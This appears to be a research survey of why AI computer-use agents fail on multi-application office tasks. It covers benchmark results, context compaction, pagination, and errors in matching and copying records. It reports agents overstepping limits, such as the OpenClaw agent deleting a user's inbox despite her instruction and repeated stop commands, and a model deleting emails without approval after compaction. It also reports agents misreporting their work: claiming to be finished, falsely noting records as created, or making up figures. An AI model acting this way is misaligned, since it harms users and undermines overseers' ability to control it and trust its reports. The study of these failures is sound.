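*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins two to four existing desktop tasks into a single assignment, or chain. The tasks in a chain are only loosely connected, so it is more reasonable to assume independence. The table applies the formula to each benchmark. For ChainWorld, it treats each whole task as one item and assumes equal numbers of chains with two, three and four tasks.

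| Benchmark and model | Share of items passed | Items | Completion predicted by the formula | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% (weighted) | about 15 | 0.0004% | 3.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% (partial score) | about 27 | less than 0.00001% | 20.6% |
| OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | about 9 | 27% | 77.7% |
| ChainWorld, GPT-5.5, all tasks given at once | 49% | 2 to 4 | 14% | 15% |
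| ChainWorld, GPT-5.5, one task at a time | 63% | 2 to 4 | 27% | 31% |

The formula comes much closer for ChainWorld, although it has less room to be wrong with so few items. It is less accurate for Claude Opus 4.7, predicting that the model would complete about 5 percent of the chains when given all the tasks at once. The model completed 11 percent.

The large discrepancies suggest that failures cluster by task, with an agent passing almost every checkpoint in some tasks and far fewer in others. For example, an agent that passes every checkpoint in 4 percent of tasks and 42 percent of the checkpoints in the rest would average about 44 percent and complete at least 4 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's results on SaaS-Bench were close to this.

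The decline in pass rates from early to late checkpoints can't explain the extra completions, because unequal pass rates lower the predicted completion rate. If two independent checkpoints each had a pass rate of 44 percent, an agent would pass both 19 percent of the time. With pass rates of 60 and 28 percent, which have the same average, it would pass both only 17 percent of the time. The extra completions must come from differences between tasks, or from checkpoints in the same task that tend to pass or fail together.

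Missed subgoals cluster more for some models than for others. On OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed similar shares of tasks, 77.7 and 74.8 percent, but Opus passed 86.7 percent of subgoals and Sol passed 93.1 percent. If tasks have roughly equal numbers of subgoals, Opus missed about 60 percent of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Sol missed about 27 percent. A person finishing the failed tasks would probably have less left to do after Sol.

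These calculations are rough. The SaaS-Bench score is weighted, so 43.9 percent is not exactly the share of checkpoints the agent passed. Tasks also differ in length, and short ones contribute most of the completions that the formula predicts. A task with six checkpoints at 65 percent each would succeed about 7.5 percent of the time. Such tasks would have to make up about half of SaaS-Bench to produce the overall 3.8 percent on their own, but Shi and colleagues describe 10 to 20 checkpoints as typical. A stronger model would need fewer short tasks to reach the same total, so short tasks may explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not a difference of several thousand times.

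Because of clustering, an agent may become more reliable on average without completing more tasks, contrary to what the formula predicts. The gains may fall mostly on tasks that remain far from complete, which may be why higher test pass rates in SWE-CoWork brought no additional completed assignments.

### How to separate the causes

A better experiment would change only where the records are kept. One version of the reimbursement task would have the personnel, accounting and customer records in three programs, as they are now, and the other would have them in three sections of a single program. Both versions would have the same fields, number of clicks, values to carry and checkpoints. The researchers would then lengthen both by the same amount, for instance by adding expense lines.

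If agents failed more often with three programs at either length, working across applications would itself be a cause. If only the extra lines lowered the score, length would be the better explanation. The two could also reinforce each other, so that switching applications did little harm in a short task and much more in a long one. To reliably distinguish a completion rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent, researchers would need nearly 400 independent runs of each version, more than the number of tasks in SaaS-Bench and WindowsWorld together.

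No published study appears to fully separate the effect of using more applications from the effect of task length. Li and colleagues came closest by comparing WindowsWorld tasks of similar length. Single-application tasks needed a minimum of 10.9 steps on average, and multi-application tasks needed a minimum of 11.3. The completion rate was 46.2 percent for single-application tasks and 14.3 percent for multi-application tasks, and the share of checkpoints passed was 65.7 percent and 35.1 percent, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that switching between applications and keeping track of their state are the main difficulties, more than the number of steps.

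The step limits make this result somewhat stronger. Agents could take up to 15 steps on single-application tasks and up to 25 on multi-application tasks, so they had more room for detours on the multi-application tasks and still did worse. But Li and colleagues do not say how many tasks were in each group. The percentages would fit 6 successes in 13 single-application tasks and 1 in 7 multi-application tasks, or multiples of these numbers. If the groups were as small as 13 and 7, the difference could easily be chance.

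The comparison also matches tasks only by number of steps. The tasks may differ in how much information the agent has to keep track of, and some failures when switching applications have nothing to do with memory. In one run, an agent copied data from Excel to paste into Word, but the switch between windows failed and it pasted the data back into Excel. An agent using APIs could not make that mistake.

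The evidence from phone tasks is less clear. In *MAS-Bench* (2025), the agent T3A completed 51.1 percent of tasks within one application and 34.0 percent of tasks across several, but the number of steps a person needs also rose, from 9.3 to 17.7. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the extra length alone would reduce T3A's success to about 28 percent, below the actual 34.0. For another agent, GUI-Owl-7B, the same calculation gives about 18 percent, but the actual figure was 8.5. Length could therefore explain all of T3A's decline but only part of GUI-Owl-7B's. Even this is uncertain, because assuming that steps fail independently exaggerates the effect of length elsewhere.

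ChainWorld's design is the best suited to separating the effect of length from that of the number of applications. Siu and colleagues built 347 chains of two, three or four tasks that span one, two or three applications, with some chains in each of the nine combinations. They drew the tasks from the same pool and kept the original graders. However, their main results compare chains by length, not by number of applications.

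Even length had no consistent effect. When agents received all the tasks at once, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 17 percent of chains with two tasks and 5 percent of those with four. GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of chains with two tasks, 4 percent with three and 13 percent with four. Siu and colleagues ran each chain only once and consider this pattern too unstable to interpret.

How the agent received the work had a clear effect. GPT-5.5 completed 15 percent of chains when it saw all the tasks at once and 31 percent when it saw them one at a time, although the tasks, applications and total step limit were the same. Part of this gain may come from the grading, because each task in the one-at-a-time version was graded immediately, so later damage to its result did not count. But the difference suggests that the number of unfinished goals an agent has to keep track of may matter separately from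 the length of the task and the number of applications.

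## Why does an agent lose information between one application and the next?

The number of steps and applications in a task doesn't show where inside the agent a date or an instruction disappears. Researchers have tested several possible causes separately, though mostly on models older than the leading models of December 2026.

### One screen at a time

When a computer-use agent switches from a finance application to a word processor, the figures leave the screen. The agent still has them only if it wrote them down or an earlier screenshot remains in its history. Screenshots take up a lot of space in the context window, so many agents keep only the latest ones. The problem is milder for agents that use APIs because each reply stays in the history as text, but these agents receive only the information they request.

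*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a mistake is no longer in view. In one task, an agent had to audit subscriptions in a finance application, save a memo in a word processor and draft a post for a social network. At step 14 it skipped seven real automatic payments and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false charges were in both the memo and the post. Editing the post would not have corrected the memo, and the real figures were only in the finance application.

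One study collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 desktop tasks, about two thirds of which used several applications. It replayed each run to a point up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, then let the same model continue with only the last 20 screenshots in its history. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 29 percent of its runs when it resumed right after the mistake and 18 percent when it resumed 20 steps later. No model completed any runs when it resumed 25 steps later, when the screenshot of the mistake was no longer in its history.

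That last drop, from 20 to 25 steps, is weaker evidence than it looks. The published percentages imply that Opus 4.8 recovered in 2 of 11 runs at 20 steps and 0 of 7 at 25. All six models together recovered in only 5 of 247 runs at 20 steps, so the recovery rate could barely fall further.

The stronger evidence comes from 1,539 cases in which the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen. Without help, agents went back to the right application in 33 percent of runs, and no run succeeded without going back. When Hu and colleagues told them where the mistake was, agents went back in 93 percent of runs, but only 9 percent of runs succeeded. Seeing only the current application helps explain why agents look in the wrong place, but not why most fail to repair the mistake once they find it. Weaker models produced most of these runs, and with the same hint, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and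 Kimi-K3 recovered in about 37 percent of all their test runs, including those within one application.

An agent looking at one application also misses changes in another. In a purchase-order task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a new chat message overrides a rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. Remembering the first message perfectly would not have helped, because its rule was out of date.

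### Long histories

A model may fail to use information that is still in its context window. Researchers use the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as the context grows. Older tests mostly asked a model to find facts in one long text, but an agent builds up its own long text as it works and has to act on it repeatedly.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on the same 15 tasks with increasing amounts of data. The tasks use local imitations of services such as Google Calendar, email and the online-shop software WooCommerce. In one, the agent collects exam dates from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The request stays the same, but the text an agent must read to see all the data grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. A program checks the final records. The table shows the share of 75 runs that succeeded at each size.

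| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8,000 tokens of data | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Opus 4.5's context window could not hold the data at 256,000 tokens, so overflow probably explains part of its result at that size. Overflow can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's decline, because its success rate had already fallen by two thirds at 128,000 tokens of data. Its runs at that size averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its context window.

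The logs show several kinds of error. One agent used the exam details on the course pages and ignored those in the emails. Another had instructions to keep the column names of an existing file, but never opened the file and used different names. A third correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later wrote 2.46 in its output.

However, more data also means more work, such as more courses to enter and more pages to fetch. A 2025 study of web agents, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes, comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Agents succeeded in 40 to 50 percent of attempts at a short version of a task, but in fewer than 10 percent when the same task was part of a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window.

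Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes instead that success declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. Mittal tested nine models on sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances. In one version, Mittal shortened the history by removing older turns and carrying the current state forward. This should have helped if length were the problem, but success fell faster as the number of operations grew.

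But a history of 32 short operations is probably too short for much context rot, so trimming it could do little good. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small or old. The result is good evidence that trimming a history can remove something the agent needs, but much weaker evidence that long histories do no harm.

None of these tests includes a leading model from late 2026. The models in LOCA-bench date from late 2025, and newer ones probably handle the same amounts of data better, given how much scores have risen on other benchmarks.

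### The first page of results

Applications rarely return all their records at once. An API may send 100 records and require the agent to request the next page, and a website may show only the top of a table until the agent scrolls. An agent that mistakes the first part for the whole takes an incomplete list into the next application, where nothing indicates that records are missing.

In one LOCA-bench run, the agent had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria and save the list to a file. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. Zeng and colleagues also found that once the data exceeded 96,000 tokens, most models stopped increasing their number of tool calls, so they read a smaller share of the data as it grew. Models that retrieved more text tended to succeed more often, but this may be because stronger models do both.

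Shepard and Salimans saw a similar failure in the spring 2026 models. When a task involved a list, such as 12 emails or 8 sales leads, the models often handled some of the items correctly and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. The agent may have received the full list and lost track of where it was, so an unread page isn't always the cause.

An agent that works through a screen can miss information because it doesn't scroll far enough to load it. Shi and colleagues found that search and scrolling failures were the main errors of Claude Opus 4.6 in the two fields with long product lists and media libraries. A better memory would not prevent these failures, because the agent's history doesn't include records it never loaded.

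### Summaries that drop the rules

Agent software usually compacts its history, replacing the older part with a summary, when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). The model that does the task usually writes the summary too. Some software compacts at regular intervals instead. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), this can happen in the middle of a subtask and erase information the agent still needs. In the reimbursement task, it could happen after the agent reads the vendor's email address but before it types the address into the accounting system.

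The best-known case occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected her mailbox to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted her entire inbox and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction.

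Yue is the only source for this explanation, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed something. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on her account, and describes an attempt to delete emails but doesn't give the extent of the loss. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it several times to stop.

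In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of incident. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools for reading and deleting mail, and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the model then received a scripted message such as "continue".

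The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The results imply that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 whose summary included it.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may still have happened because a summary can also change the goal. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

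In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that compaction preserved 17 percent of them on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7 and 98 percent, depending on the conditions.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on programming tasks. The agent had to recreate a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or build on the original's code. The model repeatedly summarized the work, and the prompt explicitly asked it to keep constraints. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that is left out is unlikely to return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

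In 44 real programming sessions, summaries preserved 81 percent of the users' 269 instructions. They dropped about 6 percent of the instructions on what to build, but 36 percent of those on how to work and 37 percent of those on what to leave alone.

Despite these losses, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same on tasks whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's work is in files, which it can read again, while the rules exist only in its history. The same probably applies to office work. An agent can look up an expense in the personnel system and find the new vendor in the accounting system, but an instruction to ask before deleting anything isn't stored in either. An agent that scores well after compaction may therefore still have lost the rules about what it must not do.

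The software also affects which rules are at risk. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the summary replaced the original request along with everything else. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the request and adds the summary, the latest action and its result. This protects rules in the request, but not a correction the user sends later or a policy the agent read in a spreadsheet.

### Notes that record a plan as a fact

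Many agents write a short note after each step and keep a to-do list. Notes can preserve information when a screenshot is lost or a summary is poor. Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit in real programming runs, where agents sometimes repeated the user's instructions as they worked. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent of the instructions in those runs, compared with at most 0.4 percent of the instructions the researchers had inserted into other conversations.

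But notes preserve false statements just as well. In the Arcturus Digital task, Claude Opus 4.6 planned at step 258 to enter the company name and save the customer. In its next note, it wrongly recorded that the company customer had been created. Fifty-two steps later, a report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000. The agent took this as confirmation and noted that all the accounting work was done. Similarly, the wrong bill date in the reimbursement task stayed uncorrected after the agent ticked off the bill in its to-do list.

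Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent based its final report in the reimbursement task more on what it had planned than on what it had observed. This is plausible, but the balance report was ambiguous and might have misled even a person who had taken no notes. Two cases from one model also can't show how often false notes cause errors. A better test would correct the note partway through a run and change nothing else. If the agent then repaired the record, that would show that the note had contributed to the error.

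*OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents lose early information when they store it only in compressed reasoning. In the paper's expense-claim task, Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence through a long run, but got exact daily allowances and attachments wrong before submitting the claim.

### Mistakes that stay in the history

A model chooses each action based on its history, which includes its own mistakes. A wrong value can spread directly into later work, as the wrong customer record did. A history full of errors might also make a model more likely to make new, unrelated ones, but this is harder to prove.

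In Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Both explanations fit this result. If an account balance is wrong, the next balance will be wrong too, even if the agent adds correctly.

Hu and colleagues tested newer models by letting each one continue from its own mistake without a warning. The models detected a problem in only 20 to 38 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 completed 85 percent of tasks from a fresh start but recovered in only 22 percent of the runs that continued from a mistake. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by the mistake, because those runs all came from tasks that GPT-5.5 had already failed once.

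Warnings had a clearer effect, because the tasks and starting points stayed the same. Without a warning, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 together recovered in 18 percent of runs. Telling them that an error existed raised this to 24 percent, and also telling them its location and type raised it to 37 percent. They could evidently repair some mistakes that they would otherwise have accepted. Few mistakes cause an error message, and across all six models, 60 percent of mistakes became apparent only at the last step.

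Training may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues point out that developers train these agents mostly on successful runs, which give them little practice in correcting a faulty history. When the team trained a small model on more successful runs, the share of tasks the model completed from a fresh start rose from 9.2 to 13.8 percent, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35 percent.

Researchers could test whether errors make unrelated errors more likely by planting mistakes in an agent's history while keeping every value needed for the next step correct. Neither Mittal nor Hu and colleagues did this, so their results mainly show that mistakes persist and spread.

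### Handing work to another agent

In some systems, a main agent gives parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context window, and combines their answers. This keeps each history short, but the main agent and its subagents share only the information they include in their messages to each other. In the scheduling task, a subagent might report that the strategy session has priority but leave out the calendar event's ID. The main agent would then have to search the calendar again before it could write the Slack message.

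Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Agent software, which offers subagents. With 128,000 tokens of data, its success rate was 26.7 percent, compared with 34.0 percent in a simple loop. In tasks on a course website, the model started many subagents to collect details of quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools they needed, so they returned nothing useful. The model then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and it eventually made up some of the details. The difference is only five or six runs in 75, and the software had other features besides subagents, so this is weak evidence against dividing the work among subagents.

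Compaction is also a kind of handoff. *RECAP* prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another agent", although the same model continues the work. When Salle and colleagues had a different, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

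Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries may work better between models from the same company, but the test covered only three papers, with two runs each. It is also unclear how far the result applies to office work, where each agent might handle a different application without access to the others.

### Would a larger context window solve the problem?

A larger window can prevent some of these losses. If the whole history fits, the software doesn't need to compact it, so no instruction can be lost in a summary. The agent can also keep more than 20 screenshots if its operator is willing to pay for them. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, early compaction hurt only GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, at 400,000 tokens. It scored about 0.60 on the research papers when compaction came late and 0.38 when it came early. It was also the oldest model, so the size of its window may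 not explain the drop.

AutomationBench shows that agents can fail without running out of room. The leading models' runs in April 2026 were short:

| Model | Steps per task (average) | Tool calls per task (average) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 29.8 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 35.4 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.4 | 43.9 | 7.6% |

Context overflow is unlikely to explain most of the failures. A single reply can be long, but to fill Gemini 3.1 Pro's window of a million tokens, each of its 35 calls would have had to add about 28,000 tokens on average. Many of these agents searched in the wrong application, skipped items in a list or reworded text that they had to copy exactly, and a larger context window would not have corrected these mistakes.

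Context rot is harder to rule out. In LOCA-bench, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 64 to 40 percent with only 32,000 tokens of data, which a dozen steps could easily produce. If something similar happened in AutomationBench, the models were using their context windows poorly, and larger windows would not have solved the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already had room for about a million tokens in April, so the rise to 56.3 percent by November probably came mostly from improvements other than larger windows.

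Larger windows should help more with long work on screens. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time. By the end of a run that long, an agent that kept only its last 20 screenshots would no longer have those from about 94 percent of its steps.

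## What goes wrong when records are matched and copied between applications?

An agent can remember everything it has read and still put the wrong data into the next application. It may have read the wrong record or an outdated value, or it may have changed a correct value while copying it. These mistakes rarely cause an error message, because the application accepts a wrong amount or another real customer's name as valid input.

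Three terms from database work help explain these mistakes. A schema is the set of record types and fields that an application uses. A join key is a value that links related records, such as the customer number on an invoice. The system of record is the application whose value is authoritative when several applications hold the same information. Employees learn most of a company's schemas, join keys and systems of record by working there for a while, but an agent has to work them out during the task.

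### The Meridian sale, mistake by mistake

An agent could make most of these mistakes on one short request in AutomationBench, to mark the sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The correct deal is for €120,000, which is $156,000 at the newer exchange rate of 1.30. There are two similar deals, one with Meridian Solutions for $150,000 and one with Meridian Corporation for $95,000. The customer's current tier is Enterprise, and the routing policy is in an email.

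| Mistake | Wrong result | Assertion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Meridian Corporation | The $95,000 deal counts as won | Meridian Corp's deal is won |
| Using the older rate, 1.10 | The notice gives $132,000 | The executive team has an email with $156,000 |
| Skipping the conversion | The notice gives 120,000 | The executive team has an email with $156,000 |
| Using December's tier, Mid-Market | The vice president of sales gets the notice | No notice to the vice president |
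| Using the tier of a similarly named company | The small-business team gets the notice | No notice to the small-business team |
| Missing the routing policy | The general sales address gets the notice | No notice to the general sales address |
| Checking support cases for Meridian Corp but not its parent | The escalation team gets nothing | The escalation team has an email with the details |

One mistake can cause several assertions to fail. Zapier requires the same details in both emails, so using the older exchange rate fails two of the six assertions. Using the older tier can fail three, because the vice president gets a notice, the executive team gets none, and the escalation team reads the wrong tier.

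None of the six assertions checks the other two deals, so an agent that marked all three as won could still pass, even though the sales figures would then include $245,000 from deals that had not been won.

A person reading the notice would have trouble spotting some of the errors. The $132,000 figure, for example, was calculated correctly, but from a rate that was in the company's own spreadsheet two weeks earlier.

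### Looking in the wrong application

Shepard and Salimans often saw agents search a customer database for data that was in a spreadsheet. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) directly measures whether agents choose the right source. Each of its 815 tasks gives the agent a catalog of 11 to 166 databases, and 618 of the tasks require more than one. In one task, the user asks about the vocals in a song with the same title as a certain film. The agent must find the film database, look up the title ("Badlands"), and use it to search a music database.

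In October 2026, the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, chose exactly the right databases in 60.6 percent of tasks. In a separate test that also required the agent to plan and run the queries, the best result was 17.0 percent. An agent could also fail that test by misclassifying the type of workflow, so not every failure would have given the user a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues say that unclear wording may also have caused some failures.

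Sometimes the request doesn't make clear which source the user means. On 105 ambiguous tasks, agents that could not ask a question chose the right databases 18 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the model. With one clarifying question, that rose to 58 to 61 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing information, which a better search would not have supplied.

Agents seem to choose the right source much more easily when there are few sources. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 questions that each involve two to six databases, and gave them a description of each database. Only 11 percent of the wrong answers came from using the wrong data. Most came from a bad plan or a faulty calculation. GPT-5 assigned these causes, and its labels fully matched a human's in only 20 of 30 runs, but GPT-5 and the human ranked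 the causes in the same order of frequency.

### Choosing the wrong record

An agent may find the right application but act on the wrong record in it. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "email Alex about the launch". The agent correctly decides to send an email but may choose the wrong Alex or attach the wrong launch document.

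In one study, five models attempted 60 tasks with similar names, several versions of a document, or references that could mean more than one thing. The agents always chose the right type of action, but without extra checks they acted on the wrong record in 24 to 26 percent of runs. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, since these tasks were built around such confusions. When the agents had to settle which record the user meant before acting, they no longer acted on the wrong one, but they completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask.

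Records can also be hard to tell apart even when their names are clear. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial-technology company that sent one customer three offers to renew its contract. The customer accepted one, and the agent must find out which. The prices in two of the offers had expired when the customer signed, so the agent has to compare each offer's expiry date with the signing date.

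Agents answered two questions of this kind correctly in 1 of 84 attempts. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists in the stronger models of late 2026. But two questions about one simulated company are not enough to show how often it occurs, and a hidden flaw in either question would have affected half or more of the attempts.

### Outdated and conflicting values

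*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between sources from conflicts between versions of the same information over time. The two exchange rates in the Meridian task are a conflict between versions. The company that Gruenbaum and colleagues simulated has conflicts between sources, in its two customer databases, Salesforce and HubSpot. HubSpot holds copies of 2,464 of the 2,500 deals in Salesforce, and some copies have a different amount or closing date.

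When two applications show different amounts, neither amount looks wrong by itself, so the agent has to know which application is the system of record. That may differ from field to field. A company might rely on its sales database for the expected value of a deal and on its accounting program for what the customer paid.

Taking the newest version works for Meridian but fails in another AutomationBench task. The agent must create an entry for a fire drill in Asana, a project management program, using the latest unread email from the facilities team. Shepard and Salimans added two emails from 29 January, one marked as a draft and the other as superseded. A policy in a spreadsheet forbids acting on either, so the agent should use an older email from 28 January. Two other emails from 28 January are decoys, one about a safety audit and one from the maintenance team.

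Sometimes the application that should be authoritative lacks the relevant fact. Gruenbaum and colleagues ask what service credit the customer Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed". The contract record in Salesforce lists zero percent, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20 points, so the cap applies and the expected answer is a 15 percent credit over ten months.

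An agent that stops at the contract record misses the salesperson's promise of a credit. The expected answer assumes that this spoken promise counts. But the salesperson also said that the credit was not yet in the contract paperwork, and a finance department might well grant nothing until it was.

A value may also go out of date after the agent has read it. *ChurnBench* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a freshness error only if the answer was correct when the agent retrieved the data. Rereading the value just before using it would prevent such an error, but would not help with Meridian's older exchange rate, which was already out of date when the agent first saw it.

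### Currencies, dates and identifiers

Even the right value may need conversion before another application can use it. In one of the datasets Ma and colleagues prepared, the same contract amount could appear as 1500000, $1,500,000, 1.5M, "one million five hundred thousand dollars" or a sum of two smaller amounts. An agent that reads only some of these forms will leave amounts out and get the total wrong, with no sign that anything is missing.

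Dates cause similar problems. In the AutomationBench scheduling task, the decoy event's description gives its time as "2:00 PM PST" (Pacific Standard Time). That is 22:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), three hours after the event actually starts. An agent that looks only for "2:00 PM" could rename this event by mistake.

Two date fields can also mean different things. *ConStruM* (2026) describes a set of hospital records in which CHARTTIME is the time of an observation and STORETIME is the time someone entered it. A model that sees only CHARTTIME could take it for either. The same confusion can arise in an accounting program between the date on a bill and the date someone entered the bill.

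Identifiers are the most important values to convert correctly, because they serve as the join keys that link records. Ma and colleagues found in interviews with six companies that different databases often format the same identifier differently, so a book might be bid_123 in one and bref_123 in another. Field names can differ too, with the book's identifier stored as "book_id" in the catalog and "purchase_id" in the reviews. About 73 percent of the questions they give agents require reconciling such keys.

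The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. In a dataset on government spending, the team had altered some contract numbers, for instance by replacing a zero with the letter O. Agents warned about this examined the data at length. Without the warning, agents made fewer tool calls, never noticed the changes and gave wrong answers.

Across the whole benchmark, however, removing such warnings changed the three agents' accuracy by at most four percentage points. The agents either noticed most of the mismatches themselves or failed for other reasons. One reason was careless text matching, such as a search for "MALE" in patient records that also found "FEMALE".

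### Dropped items and reworded text

Shepard and Salimans often saw agents leave out items when copying a list one item at a time. Code reduces this risk because a script can go through every record. In one question from Gruenbaum and colleagues, the agent must calculate what share of customers in each size class has an urgent support ticket open, which requires matching 250 customers with 3,000 tickets.

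On 27 questions whose rules were all explicit, GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly without code and 24 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 1 to 22. A script can compare every record, but the agent still has to know which comparison answers the question. On the questions with hidden facts, such as the renewal offers, running code did not improve the results of Fable 5.1 or Astra.

Agents can also change text when they copy it. On AutomationBench, they often paraphrased values that they had to copy exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that training is partly responsible. Developers reward models for concise and helpful answers, which may favor summarizing over repeating. Training also improves the average accuracy of each small piece of text, which doesn't guarantee that a long copy will be error-free.

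*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that models make mistakes even when copying strings of zeros and ones, and that extra training on the task did not eliminate the mistakes in one small model. But such repetitive strings are unusual in office work. A Zoom meeting number has only ten or eleven digits, so an agent is probably more likely to omit it or replace it with the meeting's title than to miscopy a digit.

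Rewording does the most harm when another program or person will search for the exact text. If the Slack summary says "the strategy meeting" instead of giving the event's ID, a colleague may open the wrong event. Rewording seems less harmful in the fire-drill task, where the published request asks only that the agent let the channel know. "Due on 18 February" would seem as useful as "Due: 2026-02-18", but the grader requires the second. The full email may ask for that exact wording, since Shepard and Salimans simplified the published data. If it doesn't, the fault would lie with the grader's check rather than the agent.

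### A person in place of a company

The Arcturus Digital task in SaaS-Bench, case bof_032, shows how a difference between schemas can spoil a whole set of accounts. Arcturus Digital is a client for software consulting, and Elena Vasquez is its contact person. The agent must record the client and a deal in Twenty, do the accounts in BigCapital, and set up an event in the ticketing program Pretix. Shi and colleagues followed Claude Opus 4.6 through the 398 steps of its run:

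1. In Twenty, the agent correctly created a company called Arcturus Digital and a person called Elena Vasquez.
2. At step 246, it reached BigCapital's form for new customers. To create a company there, the user should enter only the company name and select it as the display name. The agent also entered Elena's first and last names.
3. It then struggled with the display-name menu for twelve steps. At step 258, the menu offered only two versions of Elena's name. The agent noticed that the company field looked empty, and planned to select "Elena Vasquez", fill in the company and save.
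4. At step 259, it noted that the customer "Arcturus Digital" now existed. BigCapital had in fact created an individual called Elena Vasquez, with the company as a detail in her record.
5. The agent went on to create two invoices, a payment and a journal entry, all linked to Elena Vasquez.
6. At step 311, a report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with a balance of $55,000, the expected amount of the unpaid second invoice. The agent declared the accounting finished and moved on to Pretix.

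Twenty has separate record types for companies and people, and the request mentions one of each. BigCapital has a single customer form for both, and the user's choice of display name determines whether the new customer is a company or a person. The agent copied both names correctly but did not know how BigCapital would handle the two together.

The customer record is also the join key for the rest of the accounts. The grading program looked for a customer called Arcturus Digital and then for the invoices, payment and balance that belonged to it:

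| Check | Points lost | What the grader found |
|---|---|---|
| Company customer | 1 | No customer called Arcturus Digital |
| Two invoices and a payment | 6 | None for Arcturus Digital |
| Customer balance | 3 | $0 instead of $55,000 |

Together, these losses make up the 10 of 33 points that the mistake cost.

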